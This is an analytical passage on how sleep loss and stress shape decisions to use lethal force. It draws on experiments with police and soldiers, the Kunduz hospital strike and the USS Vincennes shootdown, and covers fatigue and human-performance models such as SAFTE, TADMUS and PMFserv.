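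The measured effect of sleep loss varies even among simple tests. Arithmetic output fell by about 1% for each hour awake, but speed on the vigilance test fell by only about half that, and the researchers could not say whether the task or something else caused the difference. They suggest extending the model to real jobs by measuring sleep-deprived people on both the laboratory tests and the job, then working out a conversion from one to the other. Some progress has been made with driving, where accidents in a simulator rise as the predicted vigilance score falls. But driving depends heavily on sustained attention, which may matter much less when a legal adviser reads a strike file.

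A close fit to the data can also make a model seem more precise than it is. In one experiment SAFTE accounted for 98% of the variation in performance over 54 hours without sleep, but that figure is for the average performance of 12 people. Individuals differ considerably, and Hursh, Balkin and Van Dongen report that vulnerability to sleep loss is a stable trait, so the same people tend to be affected most each time. Researchers have tried to predict this vulnerability from genes, sleep need and whether someone is a morning person, but none of these has explained much. A modeller can adjust the equations to one person using that person's test results, provided the system keeps collecting them.

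The inputs also cause errors. Planners rarely know when people will sleep, so the software estimates it from the work schedule. In studies of 51 airline pilots and 147 shift workers, the software correctly estimated whether a person was asleep or awake 85% to 87% of the time, and its estimate of the group's average sleep was correct to within a minute. Military crews may be less predictable. *Aircrew actual vs. prescriptive sleep schedules and resulting fatigue estimates* (Morris, Veksler and colleagues, 2021) found that aircrew often did not sleep when the planning software assumed they would, and that their estimated effectiveness was generally lower than the plan had predicted. A targeting cell that relied on the planned figures would usually think its people were less tired than they were.

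Most models omit workload, caffeine and hours at the screen. Veksler and colleagues have begun to address workload by combining SAFTE with a step-by-step simulation of two pilots landing a C-17 transport aircraft. They represented fatigue by reducing how much work each pilot could handle at once. Over 100 simulated landings, the tired pilots lowered the landing gear later and corrected the aircraft's course less often. The modellers chose the size of this reduction themselves and had not yet compared the results with real flights. McCauley (2024) extended a related model to cover recovery, so that employers could estimate how much time off people need before they can safely return to work.

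A team that wants to experiment can use SAFTE-R, a version of the original equations written in the statistical language R. Its publisher, the Institutes for Behavior Resources, warns that it cannot model the body clock adjusting after travel or a change of shift, and that it omits later improvements to the model. It would therefore be poor at predicting fatigue during a cell's first weeks on night shifts.

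The models can still be useful for planning. A commander can often use a model of the average person to work out which of two rosters is worse. Such a model is not nearly enough to judge whether a particular officer is fit to approve a strike at 4 a.m.

### Shooting after too little sleep

Watching drone video of a quiet building is much like taking a vigilance test, and it is well established that sleep loss harms performance on such tests. Smithies, Toth and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, reviewed 14 studies of people in demanding and mostly dangerous occupations, including soldiers, pilots and doctors. After nights of two to six hours' sleep, these people did worse on simple, monotonous tests, though not always on the monotonous parts of their actual jobs. They mostly kept up their performance on more absorbing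 tasks, unless the task required them to shift their attention and revise what they had in mind. In the warehouse case, an officer who has spent an hour preparing a strike has to make that kind of shift when a bus pulls up outside.

Few experiments have tested decisions to shoot. *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* (Scullin, Hebl and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 40 healthy civilians aged 18 to 27. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a 10:30 p.m. bedtime from Monday to Friday and the other half to a 1:30 a.m. bedtime, and everyone got up at 7:30. Wrist monitors showed that the early group slept an average of 7.7 hours and the late group 6.2. On the Friday, the participants did a computer task in which they had to decide quickly whether to "shoot" Black and White men who appeared on the screen, some armed and some not.

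The criterion was −0.155 in the short-sleep group and −0.025 in the rested group (p = 0.038), so the short-sleep group required less evidence before shooting. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The effect also depended on the target's race. Rested participants were more cautious about shooting White men than Black men, while those who had slept less were about equally ready to shoot either.

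The difference of 0.13 is close to the drop of 0.15 that led the invented targeting cell to misidentify about 35 more civilians. The consequences were smaller in Scullin and colleagues' study, where participants rarely shot unarmed men and the number of times they did so did not differ significantly between the groups. The sample was small, and the researchers had planned it to detect only a large effect. The result is suggestive, but it would be rash to treat 0.13 as a known constant in a model of targeting staff.

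The short-sleep group was slower on the vigilance test, as SAFTE would predict, but the effect on the criterion remained after the researchers adjusted for vigilance scores. If that is right, a person's readiness to shoot may change in a way that a test of alertness does not detect, which matters for anyone who hopes to use SAFTE to predict it. People cannot be relied on to notice either, since 40% of the short-sleep group believed that they had adapted.

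Scullin and colleagues also summarise other work. In one experiment, college students who had stayed up all night made more errors on the same task, especially shooting unarmed people, and caffeine did not prevent the increase. Among new police recruits, those who reported sleeping about five hours or less showed more racial bias than those who reported eight or more, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Patrol officers on the night shift were less likely than day-shift officers to prevent a death in video simulations.

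In one of at least two relevant experiments with soldiers, Smith and colleagues (2019) allowed 15 soldiers two hours of sleep a day for three days and had them shoot at enemy targets while sparing friendly ones (*Sleep restriction and cognitive load affect performance on a simulated marksmanship task*). The soldiers became slower and, in the harder version of the task, worse at telling friend from foe, although their aim stayed steady. They did not think their performance had changed. Their poorer discrimination looks more like a loss of sensitivity than the change of criterion that Scullin and colleagues found, but they had lost far more sleep than Scullin's participants, and the harder version gave them more to keep in mind.

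The second experiment, reported in *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 Dutch special-operations marines and 17 soldiers from a unit that supports special forces. Each cleared rooms in eight virtual scenarios, went a night without sleep, and then did mirror-image versions of the same scenarios. The researchers recorded how often participants fired at unarmed people and whether they checked blind spots in time. Neither measure changed significantly after the sleepless night. The marines did better than the support soldiers, averaging 0.27 wrongful shootings against 0.88, so the test could at least detect a difference in skill.

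Koedijk and colleagues allow that one sleepless night may have had no effect, or one too small for their test to detect. They also give reasons the test could have hidden a real effect. Everyone did the sleepless session second, so practice may have offset fatigue. That session began at 8:45 a.m. and ran until noon for some participants, after the hours of the night when fatigue is worst. The task was also complicated and physically active, so it may have kept people more alert than sitting at a screen would.

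For a soldier who woke at 6 a.m. on the first day, SAFTE gives a score of about 95% at 9 a.m. that day and 70% at 9 a.m. the next. The model therefore predicts a large loss of mental speed even at that time of the morning, but the soldiers chose their targets as well as before. Learning could explain this, and so could the scoring. Each session offered only four chances to shoot an unarmed person, and most of the marines made no such error, so a change would have been hard to detect.

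Another recent experiment tested the ability to hold back a response, which anyone deciding whether to shoot needs. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) kept 40 healthy volunteers awake for 40 hours. The volunteers held down a mouse button and had to release it only when a picture met certain conditions, such as being grey and showing something alive. After the night without sleep, they were slower and made more errors. Three hours' sleep the following night improved their reaction times, but they still released the button too early or for the wrong picture more often than at the start, and only a full night's sleep corrected this. Short sleeps are common in long operations, so an officer could pass a reaction-time check in the morning and still be too quick to act.

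The experiments differed in their participants, the amount of sleep lost and the task, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Military staff may also tolerate sleep loss better than students do. Smithies and colleagues discuss the possibility that people who cope badly with it leave such jobs or never enter them. The evidence suggests that sleep loss can make some people readier to shoot, or worse at telling targets apart, and that they may not notice. It doesn't show which of these effects a tired targeting officer will experience, or how large it will be, because none of the participants was doing that job. A designer who simulates a night watch would do better to run it several times, with a lower criterion, with lower sensitivity and with neither change, because the approval process needs to be safe even if fatigue affects either measure.

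### Moral judgement

A decision to shoot involves recognising a combatant and judging whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. Sleep loss may affect that second judgement separately. In *The Effects of 53 Hours of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgment*, Killgore and colleagues (2007) gave 26 healthy adults a set of moral dilemmas when they were rested and again after two nights without sleep. When sleep-deprived, the participants took longer to respond to emotionally charged dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, but not to the other questions. Sleep loss also changed how willing some participants were to accept actions that went against their moral beliefs. Those who scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less.

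Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, studied 71 Norwegian officer cadets. When short of sleep, the cadets reasoned less from general principles and more from rules. Those who had reasoned most from principle when rested changed the most.

Relying more on rules could help or hurt in targeting. A tired officer who sticks to a no-strike list will spare the hospital on it. But there is no rule for how many deaths are excessive for a given military advantage, and an officer looking for one may settle for a casualty limit or a completed checklist. Participants in both experiments responded to written dilemmas and knew that nobody would die because of their answers. The results are a reason to keep the hardest proportionality judgements away from people who have not slept, but they do not show that sleepless officers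 approve more strikes.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship fired for half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing 30 people and wounding 37. The aircrew and the American special forces they were supporting believed the target was a government compound that the Taliban had taken over.

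U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes a tired ground force and a rushed aircrew. The special forces had expected to hold a police compound in the city for 24 hours but were still there on the night of the strike, and by then they "had been fighting with little rest for almost four days". The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early in response to a call for help, so its crew had no mission briefing and no up-to-date material on the area. A communications system failed on the way. Over the city, the crew had to avoid a threat from the ground, and their new position made it harder to locate targets precisely.

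The ground force's coordinates led to an empty field. The crew looked for a building nearby and settled on a large compound 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether it was the right one, and the controller on the ground said yes 15 seconds later, although nobody in the ground force could see it. When the crew reported nine men there, the controller replied at once that the men were hostile.

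The crew later came close to discovering the mistake. Once the aircraft had moved and its sensors had become more accurate, a crew member entered the coordinates again and found the correct compound, which looked like a prison. When the crew asked for a description, the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital fitted this description well enough, and the crew went back to treating it as the target. They watched the hospital for 68 minutes before they fired. They did not check its position against the no-strike list, although the hospital had been in the military's database of protected sites for almost a year.

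Tired people could well have made some of these errors. The quick confirmations look like a low criterion, and the return to the first compound looks like the trouble Smithies and colleagues describe with revising a belief. The first shots came at 2:08 a.m., about two hours before the body clock's usual low. But a rested crew with no briefing and a vague description might have made the same choice. The people who had gone without rest for days were on the ground. The report's executive summaries do not include anyone's hours of sleep, so it is not possible to calculate a SAFTE score for the controller or the commander.

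The official accounts differ on the role of fatigue. The unclassified summary of the investigation attributes the strike to "leadership failures at many levels" and does not name fatigue as a cause. In the press release that accompanied the report, CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, attributed the strike to human errors compounded by process and equipment failures. It said fatigue and a high operational tempo had also contributed, but did not estimate how much. The military responded by retraining more than 9,000 personnel, revising its targeting procedures and loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off. None of the measures CENTCOM listed limited how long a ground force or an aircrew could go without sleep.

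## Stress: what it is and how it changes the use of force

The soldiers and aircrew in the Kunduz strike were tired, but they were also in danger and short of time, which sleep would not have changed. Stress is the mind and body's response to demands that seem to threaten a person or exceed what they can handle. Kavanagh (2005), in *Stress and Performance*, a review for the RAND Corporation, distinguishes the stressor, such as gunfire or a deadline, from the body's response, which includes a faster heartbeat, higher blood pressure and wider pupils. The same stressor can affect two people differently because one may feel able to cope and the other may not.

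Stress often comes with fatigue, fear, workload and time pressure, but each can occur more or less alone. An analyst watching an empty road after twenty hours awake is tired but has little to do and nothing to worry about. A rested, experienced planner with a week to compare weapons for a dozen buildings has a heavy workload. A rested officer with thirty seconds to answer an easy question is under time pressure. A legal adviser with a whole day to read one short file may still be stressed by the thought that a wrong answer will kill a family. Fear is the hardest to isolate because danger is a stressor. The closest example may be the jolt that a rested, idle person feels when a siren sounds, if the feeling passes as soon as they learn that the siren was a test.

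The remedies differ too. A later deadline would help the hurried officer but might only give the legal adviser longer to worry.

Researchers do not always separate stress from fatigue. Kavanagh describes an experiment by Larsen on Norwegian military students who had gone five days with little or no sleep. The students had practised a night raid on a camp of cardboard figures. For the experiment, the organisers put real people in the camp and removed the ammunition from the students' guns. In the raid, 59% of the students fired several times, and half of those had noticed movement in the camp. Some fired because they had been told to, and others were too confused to decide. Kavanagh treats the result as evidence about stress, but lack of sleep could explain it just as well.

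### Three accounts of stress and performance

The best-known account of how stress affects performance is the inverted-U curve, in which people perform best under moderate stress and worse when they are bored or overwhelmed. It goes back to 1908, when Yerkes and Dodson trained animals with stimuli of three strengths and found a weak tendency for the animals to learn best at the middle strength. Later researchers reported similar curves for people at work.

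Other researchers have found a straight-line relationship between stress and performance. Kavanagh cites one who argues that any stress drains energy and concentration, and another who argues that performance is best when stress is highest. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, reject the inverted-U curve as "over-simplistic and fundamentally flawed", partly because it relies on arousal alone, which has failed to explain the results. The curve can also fit any finding unless someone specifies in advance where the peak lies, since an improvement puts people to the left of the peak and a decline puts them to the right.

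The inverted-U curve predicts that a bored analyst and a terrified soldier will both make more mistakes in deciding whether to shoot than someone who is moderately alert. Because "performance" combines sensitivity (d′) and the decision criterion (c), the curve does not predict whether the extra errors will be shots at civilians or failures to fire at attackers.

In 1959 Easterbrook proposed that people under stress pay attention to fewer cues, dropping those at the edge of the task first. Kavanagh cites an experiment by Wallsten in which people under time pressure concentrated on a few conspicuous cues. The effect on a decision to shoot depends on which cues a person keeps. A police officer who watches only the suspect's hands may judge better than one who also looks at the suspect's face, but an analyst who keeps the label "launcher" in mind and stops looking at the yard will judge worse.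 Narrowing is therefore most dangerous when the evidence that someone is harmless is outside the centre of attention.

In *A dynamic model of stress and sustained attention*, first published in 1989, Hancock and Warm treat the task itself as a primary source of stress. On this view, even watching a quiet screen for hours can be stressful. Szalma and Teo (2012) explain that the model has three elements: the demands on a person, the person's attempts to adapt to them, and the resulting behaviour, which varies between individuals. Over a wide range of demands, people adapt and their performance hardly changes. When they have far too much or far too little to do, they can no longer adapt and their performance falls steeply. Plotted against demand, performance forms an inverted U with a long, flat top.

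On this account, a soldier might keep distinguishing fighters from civilians as the danger grows, then become much worse at it after one more demand, such as a jammed weapon. A supervisor who watched only the soldier's error rate would get very little warning.

### Police and soldiers in simulated encounters

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 eye-tracking studies, including a Dutch experiment in which the same 36 officers decided whether to shoot suspects in a video simulation under low and high threat. In the high-threat condition, a cannon fired plastic pellets at the officers' legs. The rate at which they shot unarmed suspects rose from 11.81% under low threat to 18.29% under high threat. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their criterion must have fallen by about 0.28, roughly twice the difference that Scullin and colleagues found after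 short sleep.

The timing of the shots suggests that the criterion did fall. Officers took about 380 milliseconds to shoot an unarmed suspect and about 461 to shoot an armed one, while the main measures of where and how long they looked did not differ between the two conditions. The researchers concluded that officers under threat expected a gun and began to fire before they had finished checking. This fits poorly with the idea that stress narrows attention, although people can look straight at an object without noticing what it is.

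A follow-up with 57 officers found a similar rise, from 9.74% to 16.51%, and three weeks of training did not reduce it. In another Dutch study, ordinary officers became more anxious when an opponent could fire back. Members of arrest teams did not, and their shooting accuracy stayed at about 81%. This could be because of their training or because the teams select calm people. The accuracy figure describes their aim, not their choice of target.

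In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) put 122 Canadian police officers through one long scenario with actors. Each officer went alone to a flat where a man who had been drinking sat at a table. The man picked up a knife and held it to his throat. Whatever the officer did, the man eventually threw the knife down, then drew a gun and opened fire. After the officer had shot him, a bystander quickly pulled out a mobile phone and pointed it at the officer. The officers wore belts that would give them a strong electric shock if the man hit them. Their heart rates peaked at about 150 beats a minute, twice the resting rate.

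Thirty-four officers (27.9%) made at least one lethal-force error. Nine shot the man while he was threatening only himself with the knife, 20 shot the bystander and five did both. The officers who shot the bystander mistook a phone for a weapon. Those who shot the man may have recognised the knife, but they used lethal force when waiting would have been enough.

Baldwin and colleagues measured stress reactivity with an index calculated from the timing of heartbeats. Each extra point on the index raised the odds of shooting the man with the knife by 25%, so an officer one standard deviation (4.7 points) above another had about 2.8 times the odds. Reactivity did not predict who would shoot the bystander. Heart rate alone was not related to officers' overall performance.

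Officers with more training scored higher overall, from an average of 50% for those with basic training to 74% for tactical teams. But each step up the study's eight levels of training was associated with 37% higher odds of shooting the man with the knife, and each additional year of service with 12% higher odds. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that experienced people recognise a familiar pattern and quickly apply the rule they associate with it, which is sometimes wrong for the situation.

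These estimates are fragile. Only 14 officers shot the man with the knife, which is few for a model with three predictors, and the confidence interval for training runs from almost no effect to an 88% increase per level. Baldwin and colleagues estimate that the most reactive officers had 5.7 times the odds of the least reactive, but they appear to have added the 25% increases when the model multiplies them. Multiplying gives a factor of about 160, which is hard to believe and suggests that the model does not work at the extremes. The study had no calm version of the scenario for comparison. The researchers also measured reactivity over a period that included the shooting, so firing may have caused some of the stress.

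In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person* (2021), Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues studied 24 American soldiers and marines on a close-combat course. Before the training, each cleared a building with a rifle that fired non-lethal rounds and met an armed attacker, an aggressive unarmed person and a passive unarmed person. Seven of the 24 shot at least one of the unarmed people.

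During the course, pairs of participants fired training pistols at each other in an exercise that lasted 28 minutes on average, including about five minutes of shooting. The average participant was hit 69 times, and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about sixfold. Immediately afterwards, participants underestimated the length of the exercise by 13 minutes and the number of hits by 43. Those who had shot an unarmed person before the training underestimated more than the others. Biggs and colleagues suggest that stress makes people react to whatever appears in front of them, and that instructors could use these estimates to identify trainees who are likely to shoot the wrong person. The strength of the link is very uncertain because only seven trainees had shot an unarmed person before the training. The estimated odds ratio is 93, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 5,212.

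After the training, no participant shot an unarmed person. The test statistic Biggs and colleagues report for this change matches a calculation based on the 17 participants who had held their fire from the start. The correct calculation uses the seven whose behaviour changed, and gives a weaker but still significant result (p ≈ 0.016). Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from having met unarmed people in the first test. The pistol exercise also took place after midnight, when the participants had been awake all day, so fatigue may have contributed to its effects.

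### What carries over to staff at screens

None of these participants was a targeting officer. They faced pain or a simulated attacker, held the weapon themselves and often had less than a second to decide. A sensor analyst may have several minutes to decide and no reason to fear for their life. The 25% increase in odds and the criterion shift of 0.28, like the figure from Scullin and colleagues, are not suitable as constants in a model of a targeting cell.

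The habits of thought behind the errors may carry over better. In an experiment by Keinan, described by Kavanagh, students under stress were more likely than unstressed students to answer decision problems before considering all the options. The type of stressor made no apparent difference. This was a desk task, much closer to reading a strike file than to facing a gunman. Like the Dutch officers, an analyst who expects to find a launcher could stop checking once the picture seems to fit, even if this takes ten minutes rather than 380 milliseconds.

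Kavanagh cites work by Klein suggesting that quick rules of thumb can also help people make good decisions under stress when information is incomplete. A designer therefore cannot assume that every shortcut is an error.

Targeting staff also work in groups, while the police officers in Baldwin and colleagues' scenario were alone. Driskell, Carson and Moskal found that people under stress tend to give up control to partners or superiors. A junior analyst in a targeting cell who has noticed the school across the road might then be less likely to mention it.

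### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew worked at screens, as targeting staff do, but their ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The main account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's air-defence system.

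The aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and flew towards the ship. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airport. About three minutes after take-off, a crew member reported a military identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s, and an operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens. One officer saw it climbing, jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The aircraft didn't answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away but held off. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked aircraft, began to report that it was descending. Rogers fired less than a minute later.

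| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Height just before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Flight path | Inside the civilian air corridor | Turning into an attack position |

The crew's version soon became the official one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor.

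Fogarty found a technical explanation for the military signal. The operator had selected the airliner on one console, but the device that read identification signals did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds the device kept reading signals from the area around Bandar Abbas, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Even a calm operator could have attributed that aircraft's signal to the airliner.

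The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the coordinator's console showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty relied heavily on advice from a psychiatrist and a physiologist sent by the Navy, and concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The specialists' term was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have misread or rejected figures that did not fit. He also thought that the officer coordinating air defence was weak, and took it on himself to keep the commanders informed. Towards the end he was shouting. His superiors deferred to him, the opposite of what Driskell and colleagues' finding would suggest. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him, which showed the true height.

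Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused two numbers. The distance to the aircraft was falling while its height was rising. If he had read out the distance and others had taken it for the height, or if he had mixed up the two on the console, the crew would have thought the aircraft was descending. A clearer display or a fixed wording for reports could have prevented that error however stressed the crew was.

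Checking was difficult in any case, because the captain's large screens could not show an aircraft's height as it changed and he would have had to look at a separate readout. He was following the small boats on the large screen, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that equipment fell over. This fits the narrowing of attention well, since the evidence that could have saved the airliner was on another display.

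Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have settled the matter, given the silence on the radio and the few minutes available. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

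The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, read the aircraft's height as about 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. His ship was calmer, since it was not fighting the boats. The comparison is only rough, because the airliner was not heading straight for the Sides, which also made his decision easier.

The inquiry can show that the crew misreported the data, but not that stress caused the errors. The people who explained the errors already knew the outcome, and memories had changed by then. The air controllers' supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

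### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study stress on modern warships, consider showing aircraft altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the signal reader follow the selected aircraft. Crist proposed adding measures of human effectiveness to battle simulations to find out how overload and stress affect a crew. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

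The Navy also started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to the Vincennes and to USS Stark, a frigate that an Iraqi aircraft had hit by mistake in 1987. The Stark's crew had not defended their ship in time, so the programme had to help crews avoid both failing to fire at a real threat and firing at a harmless aircraft. A lower criterion might have saved the Stark but would have made another Flight 655 more likely, so only better sensitivity could help with both errors.

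The researchers put teams through simulated air-defence scenarios, varying the workload and how ambiguous the aircraft were. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the systems then in use served even experienced officers poorly in intense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. This suggests that choosing tougher or more experienced operators would not have been enough in the Vincennes case.

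In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison (1996) describe a prototype they built with six display modules, which were meant to combine data that officers had previously had to put together in their heads. They based the design on how people actually make tactical decisions under stress, the limits of human attention and memory, and extensive advice from experts. The displays supported two kinds of reasoning. In recognition-primed reasoning, an officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer looks for the account that best fits all the evidence.

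For Flight 655, a display that supported only recognition could have made matters worse, because the crew mistakenly recognised an attack. A display built for explanation would show the steady climb, the civilian code and the air corridor beside the unanswered warnings and the single military signal. An officer would then have to account for the climb before calling the aircraft an attacker.

The programme also developed training, including a self-paced computer course for shipboard use. Kavanagh cites work by Serfaty, Entin and Johnston, the last of whom worked on TADMUS, in which trained groups communicated and worked together better under stress. In one experiment with tactical teams, training significantly changed performance, but the level of stress had no clear effect. A simulator can overload a team but cannot easily make its members believe they are about to die, so the stress in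 that experiment may have been too mild to affect performance.

The content of a crew's training matters as much as its intensity. Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners and send civilian codes. A crew that meets only attackers in training has no chance to practise holding fire, and may learn to expect an attack every time.

By the programme's last phase, Johnston, Paris and Smith were planning to study the new displays and the training together (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*). The combination matters because officers trained to question a label still need a screen that shows the evidence against it.

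## From a person's state to a predicted decision

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, General Crist proposed adding measures of human effectiveness to battle simulations. That requires calculating what a crew will do from a condition such as a night without sleep. The central part of the calculation is a performance-shaping function, a rule that converts a condition such as fatigue into a change in speed, accuracy or choice. A very simple function might increase the time an analyst needs for each file by 10% after sixteen hours awake.

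### The NATO scheme

In 2007 the NATO research group HFM-128 proposed a general way to build these calculations from three kinds of model. A scientific model calculates the person's state, a performance-shaping function converts that state into performance on a task, and an operational model combines the work of individuals into the outcome of a mission. *Moderators as a Method to Link HF to Operational Behaviour* (Lotens, Allender and colleagues, 2010) summarises the proposal.

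A person's state builds up over time. Lost sleep and jet lag change alertness, while threat changes anxiety. SAFTE is a state model because it outputs only an alertness score. In the warehouse case, a performance-shaping function would convert the analyst's alertness score at 4 a.m. into the probability of missing the family in the yard. The operational model would then estimate how often the intelligence officer, the legal adviser or the commander catches the mistake.

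The scheme reduces the number of experiments needed. If ten conditions affect alertness and a cell has twenty tasks, testing every condition on every task would take 200 experiments. If the conditions act only through alertness, 30 are enough: ten to measure their effects on alertness and twenty to measure how alertness affects each task. But a condition may also affect decisions in other ways, as short sleep appeared to do in Scullin and colleagues' experiment, and a function that used only alertness would miss that effect.

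Modellers must also decide what happens when a task demands more than a person has left. According to Lotens and colleagues, the person may work less accurately or more slowly, skip the task, postpone it or hand it to someone else. The choice matters because an analyst who slowed down would delay the strike, while one who skipped the check of the yard would let it go ahead.

The scheme suits bodily states such as temperature better than decisions, because a decision is a choice between separate options that somebody first has to think of. Lotens and colleagues suggest tracking how confident a person is in their reading of the situation and how well they think each option would serve the goal. These variables may show when someone is about to decide, but the decision can still be wrong. The coordinator on the Vincennes, for example, seems to have been convinced that the airliner he was tracking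 was an F-14.

In the operational model, a mission succeeds if it achieves its aim, and casualties, including those among neutral people, count as costs. A simulation scored this way could record a strike that destroyed a launcher and killed a family as a success. A designer who wants to prevent unnecessary force would have to report those deaths as a separate result.

### Sandia's ratings of 47 factors

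The US government's Sandia National Laboratories wanted to add people to its simulations of an Army brigade. It had already found that assuming soldiers went 72 hours without sleep raised the unavailability of command vehicles by 30%. To find out what else mattered, Miller and Lawton drew up a grid of 47 factors and 22 military tasks (*Human Performance Modeling for System of Systems Analytics*, 2006). They filled in one copy from published research and sent blank copies to an Army Reserve major who had commanded a special forces detachment and a former Marine sergeant who had interrogated prisoners in Iraq.

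The raters scored each of the 1,034 combinations as 0 for no effect, 1 for a mild loss of performance (10–30%), 2 for a moderate loss (35–65%) or 3 for a severe loss (70–100%). A factor's overall score was the sum of its points across the tasks. The most harmful factors included combat injury, cognitive fatigue, inadequate training, physical fatigue, thirst, stress, poor perception and chemical agents.

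The sergeant's ten worst factors included nine from the research-based list, and the major's included six. The major first marked most of the grid as severe, but changed the ratings after the researchers explained that they needed more variation. Two raters are too few to tell how much the ranking would change with two others. The tasks came from the jobs of infantry, medics, fuel suppliers, scouts, and gun and tank crews, so the ratings are at best indirect evidence about a targeting cell.

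The scoring also favours factors with mild effects on many tasks over those with severe effects on a few. A factor with a mild effect on all 22 tasks scores 22 points, while one with a severe effect on seven tasks and none on the rest scores 21. A factor with a severe effect on only the decision to open fire would score 3, although it might be the most important one for preventing needless deaths.

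### One decision in PMFserv

Miller and Lawton start with a soldier who performs perfectly, and each factor then reduces that performance. PMFserv, a program from the University of Pennsylvania, instead gives each simulated person a body, emotions and values, and calculates a choice from them. Silverman, Cornwell and O'Brien (2003), in *Human Performance Simulation*, describe a test in which a school bus stops at a bridge checkpoint. Women and children get out, with six attackers hidden among them. The program runs the same cycle for each soldier guarding the bridge at every tick of the simulation's clock.

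The program first updates the soldier's levels of energy, sleep, injury and other physical conditions, and uses them to calculate fatigue. It then combines fatigue with time pressure and the stress of recent events into a single stress figure. Silverman and colleagues use a rule of thumb for this step because very few studies have measured how different stressors combine.

The stress figure then determines which of five coping modes the soldier is in, based on thresholds that the modeller can set differently for each simulated person. The modes come from a theory of decision-making developed by the psychologists Janis and Mann.

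| Coping mode | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Unconflicted adherence | Notices nothing new and carries on as before |
| Unconflicted change | Chooses the next step using old information |
| Vigilance | Looks at everything again and picks the most useful action |
| Defensive avoidance | Looks again, but not at whatever is causing the most stress |
| Panic | Cowers or runs away |

Each person or object a vigilant soldier sees comes with a list of possible actions. The program compares these actions with the soldier's goals, standards of behaviour and preferences. Achieving a goal produces joy, for example, and breaking a standard produces shame. The program uses 11 pairs of opposite emotions. It adds up the good and bad feelings the soldier expects from an action and divides by 11 to get the action's usefulness, or utility, on a scale from −1 to +1.

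Suppose the soldier expects 0.6 units of joy from firing, because it may stop the attack, but 0.8 units of shame, because the orders forbid shooting civilians. Leaving aside how likely each outcome is, the utility of firing is −0.2/11, or about −0.02. Holding fire brings 0.5 units of pride and 0.3 of distress, for a utility of about +0.02, so the soldier holds fire. If the modeller had given the orders less weight, so that the expected shame was 0.3, firing would score about +0.03 and the soldier would shoot.

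The coping modes can produce specific mistakes. A soldier in defensive avoidance whose main source of stress is a man with a gun will not notice the man drop it, and may shoot him after he has surrendered. But panic in this model leads only to cowering or flight, so a simulated soldier who panics cannot fire wildly into the crowd, though a real one might.

In an early run of the checkpoint scene, all the characters fired continuously but none died, because nobody had calibrated the aiming routine and they were shooting straight up. Once the team fixed it, the outcome varied with how tired or alert the guards were. This shows that the program could work as intended, but not that real guards would behave the same way.

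Silverman and colleagues also simulated protests, in which unemployed young men stayed to loot while most other people fled. This matched published descriptions of riots, but the match is less impressive because they had put a lot of work into choosing the characters' values. They claim only a surface resemblance to real events.

### How the combining rule changes the answer

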